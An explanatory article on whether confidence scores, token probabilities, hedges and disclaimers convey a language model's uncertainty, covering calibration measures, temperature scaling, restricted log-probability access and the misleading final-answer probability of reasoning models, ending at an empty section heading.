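# Whether confidence scores and disclaimers convey uncertainty in a language model's reasoning

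## Which uncertainty a signal could convey, and how to test it

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that continues text, for example by writing an answer after a question. People use LLMs to look up facts, check calculations, write software and ask about symptoms. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer is usually as fluent and steady in tone as a right one. Signals that can help a reader judge an answer include a probability computed from the model's output, a confidence figure that the model writes on request, cautious wording, and a notice that AI can make mistakes. Researchers study most of these signals under the names uncertainty quantification and confidence estimation.

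Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, so a reader may hope that a signal reflects doubt in that reasoning. Whether it does depends on what doubt means. It could mean that the model is likely to be wrong, that it is likely to answer differently on another try, or that a particular step in its reasoning is poorly supported. A signal that tracks one of these may miss the others.

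### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far, including the user's question, to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called the token probability. The software then picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.85 and "Sydney" 0.10, and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. Most runs would then correctly name Canberra, but about one in ten would name Sydney in an otherwise identical sentence.

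This random pick is called sampling, and it is the main reason the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable. But *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that the output of commercial services is not fully repeatable even at that setting.

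A reasoning model writes a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, starts up high and ends up ground, and starts dry and ends up drowned. A model without a reasoning stage immediately answers that it is a sugar cube and defends this line by line. A reasoning model goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, writes that it thinks the coffee bean fits better, and then states without qualification that the answer is a coffee bean. Someone who reads only that final statement cannot tell that the model considered two other candidates.

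The two stages are easy to write down. In the notation of Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, slightly simplified, a model facing a question $q$ produces a trace $c$ with probability $p(c \mid q)$, and then an answer $a$ with probability $p(a \mid q, c)$. The second quantity is the answer-token probability, and it belongs to one particular trace. The chance of getting the answer $a$ on a fresh run, whatever the trace, is an average over all the traces the model might write:

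$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid q)\, p(a \mid q, c).$$

There are too many possible traces to compute this sum exactly, so one can only estimate it by running the model repeatedly and counting the answers. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is one sample from a distribution, and that studying it alone is a poor guide to how the model reaches its decisions. This matters to a person who sees only one answer, because $p(a \mid q, c)$ can be close to 1 on every run while $p(a \mid q)$ is much lower, when different traces lead to different answers.

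### The signals that can come with an answer

A model has to compute token probabilities to write any answer, but users can't always get them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject any request for them, according to the documentation for Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

Stated confidence is a number or a graded phrase ("80% sure", "fairly confident") that the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. The model produces it token by token, like any other text. Whether it draws on anything inside the model that could properly be called confidence is an empirical question.

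Hedges and caveats are part of the answer itself. A hedge is wording such as "probably" or "I think" that weakens a claim. A caveat is a statement of a specific limit or doubt, such as "this dose assumes an adult with healthy kidneys." Caveats can be more useful than hedges because they give the reader something to check, but they are harder to score, and most of the formal measures below don't cover them.

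A disclaimer is a general notice, such as "AI can make mistakes", that does not depend on the particular claim. The same notice appears under a sum the model always gets right and under a legal citation it made up.

These signals can disagree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) stresses that a model's token probabilities may match its accuracy well while its stated confidence matches it badly, or the reverse. The paper also notes that users, and the automated programs that increasingly act on a model's output, have access only to the generated text. People relying on an answer therefore often don't see its token probabilities, the signal researchers can most readily analyse.

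Anyone who can rerun the model can also ask the same question twenty times and measure the agreement across samples, which is the share of runs that reach the same answer. This is one way to estimate intrinsic confidence, the model's own certainty as shown by its probabilities, internal activations or repeated samples, as opposed to how certain its wording sounds.

### What there is to be uncertain about

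Most people who look at a confidence score want to know the chance that the answer is wrong. A single answer to a factual question is either right or wrong, so "70% likely to be right" can be tested only across a group of answers with the same score.

The spread of answers over repeated runs is different because it concerns only the model. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the capital of France to distinguish uncertainty from confidence, two terms people often use interchangeably. Strictly, uncertainty is a property of the model's whole distribution over possible answers, such as Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, while confidence is a property of one answer, such as the probability of Paris. Neither definition depends on which city is actually the capital.

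A reader who wants to check an answer might care more about doubt at particular steps, because a score for the whole answer doesn't show where to look. *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a school problem about the cost of pencils and notebooks. Two of the three sample solutions work out the costs in different orders and reach the same correct total. The third resembles a correct solution until its fourth step, where it applies a wrong operation. A useful step-level signal would flag that step but not the harmless difference in order.

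The spread of a model's answers differs most clearly from their accuracy when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. The paper counts an error as self-consistent only if the model's answer at temperature 0 and fifteen more answers drawn with sampling switched on all mean the same thing and are wrong. For example, if a model had learned in training that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it would give that answer every time, so agreement across samples would be 100% and accuracy zero. A signal that faithfully reported the spread would then report no uncertainty, even though every answer was wrong.

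A model's answers can also vary widely when there is little or no chance of error. For example, a model asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 may answer 11, 13, 17 or 19 on different runs, and all four are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use the standard term for this, aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself, for instance because it has several valid answers or leaves something unsaid. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model lacks, and more training data or a search could reduce it. The difference affects what to do next, because looking things up won't settle a question that has four right answers.

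A model can also sample the right answer by luck. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use the term "fragile success" for cases where the model answers correctly although a different answer had the higher probability at the end of that trace. The user sees a correct answer, but the spread of probability across answers gives good reason for doubt.

Uncertainty about whether the steps are correct is distinct from uncertainty about the answer and from token probability. In a smaller version of the shopping problem, four pencils cost 50 cents each and three notebooks cost 2 dollars each, so the total is 8 dollars. A trace that puts the pencils at 3 dollars and the notebooks at 5 also reaches 8, even though both of those steps are wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) takes its title from the possibility that a correct answer can follow incorrect written steps. Liu and colleagues observe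 that a model may also give high probability to the tokens of a flawed step, and low probability to those of a correct step that is unusual.

Steps are also difficult to use because the written trace may not record the computation that produced the answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* cautions that a broken trace does not prove that no useful reasoning took place inside the model. "Doubt in the reasoning" could therefore mean doubt about what the trace says or doubt about the process that led to the answer. A person reading the trace can assess only the written steps.

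### Testing a signal against the truth

To test whether a signal conveys how likely an answer is to be wrong, we need a confidence score $c_i$ between 0 and 1 for each answer $i$, and a label $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Labels are easy to assign for arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and code with tests. It is much harder to define "right" for an essay or a piece of advice, so the measures below are less meaningful for those.

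A signal is calibrated if its figures match the accuracy of the answers that carry them:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

Of the answers marked 70%, seven in ten should be right. To measure how far a signal falls short of this, researchers usually compute the expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort the $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by their confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

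$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

ECE measures how closely confidence scores match the proportion of answers that are correct. It assumes that each score is meant as a probability of being correct. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) warns that a score built from token probabilities is not necessarily such a probability. The paper uses ten equal-width bins by default to calculate ECE.

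The Brier score skips the bins and takes the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

The score measures how far the confidence figures are from the outcomes, answer by answer, so lower is better. It penalises both a misleading level of confidence and a failure to tell good answers from bad. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average.

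Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name comes from a way of drawing it, but the quantity has a simpler reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

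A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the value.

An example with ten answers, seven right and three wrong, shows how differently these measures behave. One signal gives 90% confidence for every answer. All ten fall into the same bin, where accuracy is 0.7 and confidence is 0.9, so the ECE is 0.20. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

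Another signal gives 60% for each right answer and 50% for each wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in all 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 1. But every answer at 60% is right, a gap of 0.4, and every answer at 50% is wrong, a gap of 0.5. The ECE is therefore 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.43, more than twice the ECE of the signal that never changes. The table adds two variations.

| Signal on the ten answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
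|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 60% for each right answer, 50% for each wrong one | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.187 |
| The same, but one wrong answer also gets 60% | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.198 |

The constant 70% has no calibration error, but it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 60% on answers that are right 60% of the time. This is why *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on stating confidence before and after reasoning, reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score. In the bottom row of the table, raising the score of one wrong answer makes the signal strictly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score worsens, as it should, but ECE improves from 0.43 to 0.32 because the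 added error brings the accuracy of the 60% group closer to 60%.

The choice of bins also affects the ECE. The figure of 0.43 depends on the 50s and the 60s falling into separate bins. If all ten answers go into one wide bin, the average confidence is 0.57 against an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is only 0.13, even though the signal hasn't changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers seldom justify their choice of bins, which matters when that choice can change the result this much.

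Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider a ranking less interpretable and less useful in deployment than a number whose value means something. Yona and colleagues want researchers to prioritize discrimination, arguing that calibration averages over many answers and so hides the failure to pick out the bad ones. They don't fully trust AUROC as a measure of discrimination, and would rather see how many good answers one has to discard to reach a given error rate.

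An editor with time to check only three of the ten answers would find all three errors by checking the lowest scores under the 60/50 signal, but would have to pick at random under a constant signal and would find 0.9 of an error on average. A hospital deciding whether a tool is accurate enough to use at all needs the 70%, and the 60/50 signal would mislead it. For a reader who wants to know *which* answers to doubt, discrimination matters more, because poor calibration can often be repaired. Someone with a set of answers already marked right or wrong can learn that this signal's "60%" means "right" and its "50%" means "wrong", and relabel the scale, but relabelling can't separate answers that all have the same score. The repair also requires marked answers, which a person with a single answer on the screen doesn't have.

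A disclaimer is the same under every answer, so it cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

### Testing a signal against the model and its steps

None of these measures asks whether a signal matches the spread of answers. A separate standard, faithful expression, does. Wording is faithful when it sounds as certain as the model's intrinsic confidence is high, whether or not the answer is right. Yona and colleagues estimate intrinsic confidence in a claim $A$ by sampling $k$ further answers, counting the number $d$ that contradict it, and taking the share that do not:

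$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = \frac{k - d}{k}.$$

They compare this with the claim's decisiveness, $\mathrm{dec}(A)$, the probability a reader would give the claim based on its wording alone. The closer the two numbers are, the more faithful the wording. Suppose ten runs on the coffee riddle give "coffee bean" six times and "pencil" four times. The intrinsic confidence in "coffee bean" is then 0.6, so "It's probably a coffee bean" would be roughly faithful. "The answer is a coffee bean" would be unfaithful because it conveys more confidence than 0.6, even though it answers the riddle correctly.

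Yona and colleagues favour this standard partly because it looks attainable. A model would only need to detect the 0.6 and choose words to fit, not determine whether 0.6 corresponds to the truth. They say "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well contradict itself. They also warn against hedging every answer equally, which could match the overall error rate but give no information about any single answer.

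A model that gives Sydney as Australia's capital on every run, without a hedge, meets this standard even though it is wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and leave them to be addressed through better training and wider knowledge. That position is consistent, but readers will ordinarily take "I am confident" as a claim about Australia, not about how consistently the model gives the same answer. Faithful wording can therefore still lead to overreliance, the acceptance of a model's answer when it is wrong.

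Doubt about steps needs a separate test, although the formulas can stay the same. Each step gets its own confidence score and a label for whether it is correct, and the test checks whether the faulty steps received lower scores. Labeling takes most of the work, because a person or another program has to judge every line of the working. An answer key isn't enough because it covers only the final answer. In the shopping problem that reached 8 dollars through two mistakes, the answer matches the key, so a confidence score of 99% would be rated almost perfect.

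## What a token probability measures

At each step a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each one, which makes them all positive, and divides by the total, which makes them add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

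Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens matter after "The capital of Australia is", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. A high temperature pulls the probabilities together and a low one pushes them apart:

| Token | Logit | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 | 0.982 | 0.867 | 0.665 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.018 | 0.117 | 0.245 |
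| Melbourne | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.090 |

The cities are in the same order in every column, and the model's knowledge of Australia is the same too. "98% for Canberra" therefore means little without the temperature used to calculate it. Researchers usually read token probabilities at temperature 1, the setting at which the model learned to predict text.

Software usually reports the natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability. In the middle column, this value is −0.14 for Canberra and −4.14 for Melbourne. A value of 0 would mean a probability of 1, or certainty.

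### The probability of a whole answer

Most answers take more than one token. To get the probability of a number with several digits, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Oops, Wait*, fix the digits already written, read the probability of the next one, and multiply. If "4" has a probability of 0.9 as the first digit, and "2" has 0.8 once the 4 is in place, then 42 has a probability of 0.72. The same rule gives the probability of any answer $a$ with $n$ tokens after a text $x$:

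$$p(a \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}).$$

An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Each of these is at most 1, so the product tends to shrink as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a fifty-token answer has a probability of 0.005. The longer answer scores lower because it contains more places where the model could have written something else, which doesn't make it a hundred times more doubtful.

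The usual remedy is length normalisation, which averages the log-probabilities instead of adding them and then exponentiates the result. This gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so both answers score 0.9.

Averaging token probabilities makes doubt about a single word harder to see. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.10 in the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney." and the other six tokens, including the full stop, have 0.99 each, the product is 0.09, the geometric mean is 0.71 and the arithmetic mean is 0.86. Only the probability of "Sydney" matters to the reader, and adding more high-probability words would raise both means further above it.

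Placeholder values can also distort these averages. OpenAI reports a token's log-probability only if the token is among the 20 most likely at its position, and otherwise returns −9999. In an answer of 100 tokens, one placeholder lowers the average to about −100 and the normalised probability to effectively zero.

The product of token probabilities also measures only one wording of an answer, and length normalisation doesn't fix this. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, point out that a model asked for the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.30. The total probability of answering Paris is then 0.95, but no single wording scores above 0.40. Finding the full total would mean adding the probabilities of every wording with the same meaning,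 and nobody can list them all. Nakkiran and colleagues instead draw 50 answers per question, group them by meaning, and use the largest group's share as the confidence score.

### How expected the text is

All of these figures measure how expected a piece of text is, given the text before it. The probability that the claim in the text is true is a different quantity, which can be higher or lower.

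"Paris" and "It's Paris" give the same answer about the capital of France, so part of the probability of each depends only on style. The preceding text can also make a false statement likely. After "The flat-earther's pamphlet explained that the Earth is", a good model gives "flat" a high probability because it is the likely next word, which isn't evidence about the Earth's shape. Similarly, after a line of working that ends in "3 + 6 =", the token "9" is nearly certain, even if the 3 came from a mistake two lines earlier.

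A token probability can depend on who appears to have written an answer, even though that doesn't change whether the answer is true. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite experiments in which chat models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer presented as the user's.

### When the two come close

Most of these complications disappear when a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter and no reasoning. The whole answer is one token, so length doesn't affect its probability, and each option has only one wording. The probability therefore mainly reflects the choice between A, B, C and D.

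That still leaves the question of why the probability of "B" should match how often B is right. The explanation lies in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The penalty for each prediction is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take all the questions on which a model gives its favoured option 0.7, and suppose that option is right only 60% of the time. Treating the other options as one, the average penalty is

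$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 = 0.696.$$

If the model lowered its figure to 0.6, the penalty would fall to 0.673. Training to reduce the penalty should produce this easy improvement, which would leave the model calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in their sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its log loss. The proof covers answers of any length, once they are grouped by meaning. They don't show that real models reach that state, but they treat it as a plausible assumption about pre-training.

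The argument also requires that a model can in effect predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to answer "Paris". Otherwise it can't lower its confidence in "Paris" answers. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. They used school mathematics questions and models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the add-on learned to predict the distribution well, the model was also better calibrated. The requirement tends to fail when a model writes out long working before its answer, because it often can't predict the result in advance.

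### What post-training changes

The early evidence came from multiple-choice tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that large pre-trained models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the option letters. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported the same for GPT-4 after pre-training, but much poorer calibration after post-training. Post-training is the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Both results come from models that are now several generations old.

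More recent work finds the same pattern. In September 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still described pre-trained models as reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training as harmful to calibration even where it raises accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues ran the broadest test, covering more than 650 combinations of model, question set and style of answer, with models of up to 72 billion parameters. They calculated confidence from 50 sampled answers, not directly from token probabilities, so their result concerns the spread of a model's answers. Nearly all the pre-trained models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Many of the post-trained versions were not, and most of those were overconfident.

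A comparison of three versions of one model helps to locate the cause of poor calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested a pre-trained Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, a version further trained on example conversations, and a third version additionally trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The first two, both trained with the log loss, were fairly well calibrated. The third, whose additional training used direct preference optimisation, was poorly calibrated.

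Rewards could have this effect because a model is right most often if it always gives the likelier answer. Suppose a question has two options and the evidence gives A a 70% chance of being right. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time, while one that answers A on 70% of its runs and B on the rest is right only 58% of the time ($0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3$). Training that rewards only right answers therefore pushes the model's probability of answering A towards 1, and that probability no longer reflects the 70% chance that A is right.

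Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense partly blame the conversational format, citing the finding about answers presented as the model's own. The Mistral comparison suggests that conversation training alone does less harm than preference training, but it covers only one model family, and both causes could contribute.

### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a way round the problem of wording. The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer is true. The reply needs only one token, so one can read off the probabilities of "True" and "False" (or of "yes" and "no") and compare them:

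$$p(\text{True}) = \frac{P(\text{“True”})}{P(\text{“True”}) + P(\text{“False”})}.$$

If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 on tokens that would start some other reply, the result is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. The method yields one number even when the answer is a long paragraph. Unlike with stated confidence, the model never writes a figure.

This comes closer to what a reader wants, because the token is a verdict on the answer. But its probability is still a prediction of text. If training has made "True" the model's normal reply when it reviews its own work, "True" will have a high probability even when the answer is wrong.

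### Which tokens to count

When an answer comes with written working, a confidence score based on token probabilities can include all of the tokens or only some of them. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on just over 2,000 mathematical word problems. The study used five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model wrote out its working and then a final number.

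Ma and colleagues computed confidence as the arithmetic or geometric mean of the token probabilities in either the final number or the whole response. They also tried the true-or-false question and a method called Monte Carlo dropout. For dropout, they held the written response fixed, ran the model several times with random parts of the network switched off, and took large changes in its predictions for the final number to mean low confidence.

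The table shows the ECE for two of the models (lower is better). GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and GSMHard has the same kind of problems with larger, more awkward numbers.

| Model and problems | Accuracy | Final number, arithmetic mean | Whole response, arithmetic mean | Whole response, geometric mean | True or false? | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.097 | 0.149 |
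| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.333 | 0.152 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.183 | 0.028 |

The token probability of the final number did worst as a source of confidence. For the Qwen reasoning model, its expected calibration error (ECE) equaled the error rate, at 0.042 where 4.2% of answers were wrong and 0.190 where 19% were. Assigning 100% confidence to every answer would produce the same scores.

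Averaging token probabilities over the whole response gave a lower ECE than using the final number alone in all 15 combinations of model and problem set with the arithmetic mean, and in 13 with the geometric mean. Ma and colleagues explain this by following the average token probability through the response. Right and wrong responses start out alike, because many of them open with the same phrases. The average then becomes slightly higher in responses that end correctly than in those that don't, though no single token is enough to identify the error. On GSMHard the geometric mean did better than the arithmetic mean for all five models, which fits its greater sensitivity to an occasional improbable step.

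The very low figures in the table need care, though. Most tokens in fluent text are easy to predict, so the average probability over a whole response tends to be high whatever the problem. If a model's accuracy happens to be close to that average, the ECE will be small partly by coincidence. Llama's accuracy fell from 82% to 35% between the two sets, and its ECE with the arithmetic mean rose from 0.053 to 0.457, as expected if the average token probability stayed near 0.8 on both. The comparison also relies on calibration error and the Brier score, neither of which isolates discrimination.

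The true-or-false question helped only the two ordinary Llama models. For the smaller one on GSMHard, the question gave an ECE of 0.251, compared with 0.725 for the final number. For the two Qwen models and a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, asking the question was hardly better than reading the final number. Appending the question to the original response, instead of submitting everything again, reduced token processing by 88% and gave an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations.

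Dropout had the lowest ECE on GSMHard for every model, but Ma and colleagues chose the share of the network to switch off separately for each model and problem set, using 100 problems with known answers. This choice greatly affected the ECE. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, raising the share from 10% to 15% increased the ECE on those 100 problems from 0.159 to 0.510. The method also needs about five extra passes through the model, and someone using a hosted service can't switch off parts of the network.

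### Correcting the figure with marked answers

The most common way to repair poor calibration is temperature scaling, which adjusts the $T$ in the softmax formula after training. It uses a held-out set of questions that weren't used in training to find the $T$ at which the probabilities best fit the marks. It then divides the logits by that $T$ only when computing a confidence, so the text the model writes doesn't change. In the Australian example, a fitted temperature of 2 would lower the probability for Canberra from 0.867 to 0.665.

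Ma and colleagues fitted temperatures between 1.67 and 4.48 to the final-number probabilities. All are above 1, so every model was overconfident on every problem set. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.622 to 0.091. Isotonic regression, which replaces the single $T$ with any curve that never slopes downwards, reduced it to 0.064. Fitting to as few as 50 marked answers gave most of the benefit, and fewer were needed for hard problems than for easy ones because the models' confident mistakes show up more often on hard problems.

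These gains are weak evidence of better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The Qwen reasoning model's expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K fell from 0.042 to 0.015, but its scores had been close to 100% for almost every answer, so the improvement would hardly help a reader find the 4% that are wrong.

A correction may also fail on other questions or other models. Corrections fitted on GSM8K improved calibration on the harder GSMHard, but when Ma and colleagues fitted Llama's correction on GSMHard and applied it to GSM8K, the ECE rose by about 0.2. Applying Qwen's GSM8K correction to Llama on the same problems raised the ECE by 0.458 with isotonic regression and 0.658 with temperature scaling. The reliability of a corrected "80%" therefore depends on how closely a new question resembles those used to fit the correction, which users rarely know.

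Temperature scaling also leaves the model unchanged. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes adjusting the model and its calibration together, using one training objective to limit overconfidence and another to preserve the model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad.

### Who can obtain token probabilities

All of this requires token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading models increasingly withhold. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they reject such requests. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so developers can still get token probabilities from them for answers without reasoning.

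Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through software written for OpenAI's models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the service ignores requests for log-probabilities without raising an error and always leaves the field for them empty.

A log-probability can show that another word was nearly as likely, but not why the model preferred the one it wrote. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) therefore overstated what log-probabilities reveal when it announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025 with the words "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. The reply was that this is intended and that the 3.X models no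 longer return log-probabilities.

Developers are also losing control over temperature. OpenAI tells them to omit the setting when a GPT-6 model reasons, and Anthropic's compatibility service returns an error for any value below 1 on Claude 4.7 and later models. According to *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek accepts the setting when its model reasons but ignores it. Users of these services therefore can't run the model at temperature 0 to see its most likely answer.

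People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still read every token probability, including those in the reasoning trace. That is why Ma and colleagues, like most researchers who study these signals, worked with small open models. Outsiders currently can't test how well the token probabilities of GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models match their accuracy.

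## Why the final answer's probability misleads after reasoning

A reasoning model can assign 99% probability to its final answer on every run and still give different answers on different runs. The 99% is the answer-token probability, $p(a \mid q, c)$, which is the probability of answer $a$ given the question $q$ and the reasoning trace $c$ from that run. The chance of getting the same answer on a new run, $p(a \mid q)$, is the average of $p(a \mid q, c)$ over all the traces the model might write, weighted by how likely each one is.

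Take a question with two options, A and B. In six of ten runs the trace ends in favour of A, and in four it ends in favour of B. Each time, the model gives the favoured option a probability of 0.99. The chance of getting A on a fresh run is then

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598.$$

The displayed score would be 99% on nearly every run, whether the answer was A or B. Only one of them can be right, so at least four in ten of these 99% answers would be wrong. The score also wouldn't help rank the answers, because right and wrong ones would both get 99%.

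Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define an answer's probability at each point in a trace by averaging over all the ways the trace could continue from there. In the example, the probability of A is 0.598 before the reasoning begins and either 0.99 or 0.01 at the end. Six runs in ten end at 0.99 and four end at 0.01, so the average over all runs stays at 0.598 throughout. The reasoning therefore makes neither answer more likely overall. The final 99% looks like a gain in certainty only because it is the probability of whichever answer the trace happened to reach.

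If all ten traces had ended in A, the displayed 99% would match the chance of getting A again. The score misleads when the reasoning could have ended in a different answer, which is when a reader most needs a warning.

A model that answers without reasoning first has to divide its probability between A and B in the answer itself, so a 60/40 split can show up in the token probabilities. Most experiments compare the score after reasoning with this direct-answer score, which takes much less compute to obtain than the full sum over reasoning traces.

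### The effect in vision-language models

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested five open-weight vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, on four sets of questions. Ordinary models answered either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The study also compared one of these models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason.

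Several of their scores use only the tokens of the final answer. One is the probability of the whole answer. Another is mean token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at each token of the answer and averages the results. The entropy at one token is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

A 60/40 split gives an entropy of 0.67 and a 99/1 split gives 0.06, so low entropy counts as high confidence.

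Welch and colleagues judged each score by its prediction rejection ratio, a measure of discrimination. To compute it, they discard the answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and plot the error rate of those that remain. With a useful score, the error rate falls faster than it does when answers are discarded at random. The ratio is the area between the score's curve and the random one, divided by the same area for a perfect ranking, in which every wrong answer is discarded first. It is 1 for a perfect score, 0 for one no better than random, and negative for one that tends to give right answers lower confidence than wrong ones.

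The table shows the results on MathVista, a set of mathematical problems about charts, diagrams and other images.

| Signal on MathVista | Instruct, answering at once | Instruct, reasoning on request | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Probability of the answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Mean token entropy of the answer | 0.413 | 0.171 | −0.056 |
| Asking the model "yes or no" about its answer | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
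| Agreement across ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

As the model reasons more, its accuracy rises and the scores computed from the answer's tokens become almost useless. Using mean token entropy to choose which answers to discard ends up slightly worse than discarding them at random. Agreement across samples starts as the weakest of the four signals and becomes by far the strongest.

Running the model ten times gives this benefit only if one compares the answers themselves. Welch and colleagues also scored the ten runs by averaging the log-probability that each run gave to its own answer. In the A/B example, every run would give its own answer a probability of 0.99, so the average would indicate near certainty despite the six-to-four split. On MathVista, the ratio for this score fell from 0.440 in the Instruct model to 0.036 in the Thinking model.

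### Implicit answer conditioning

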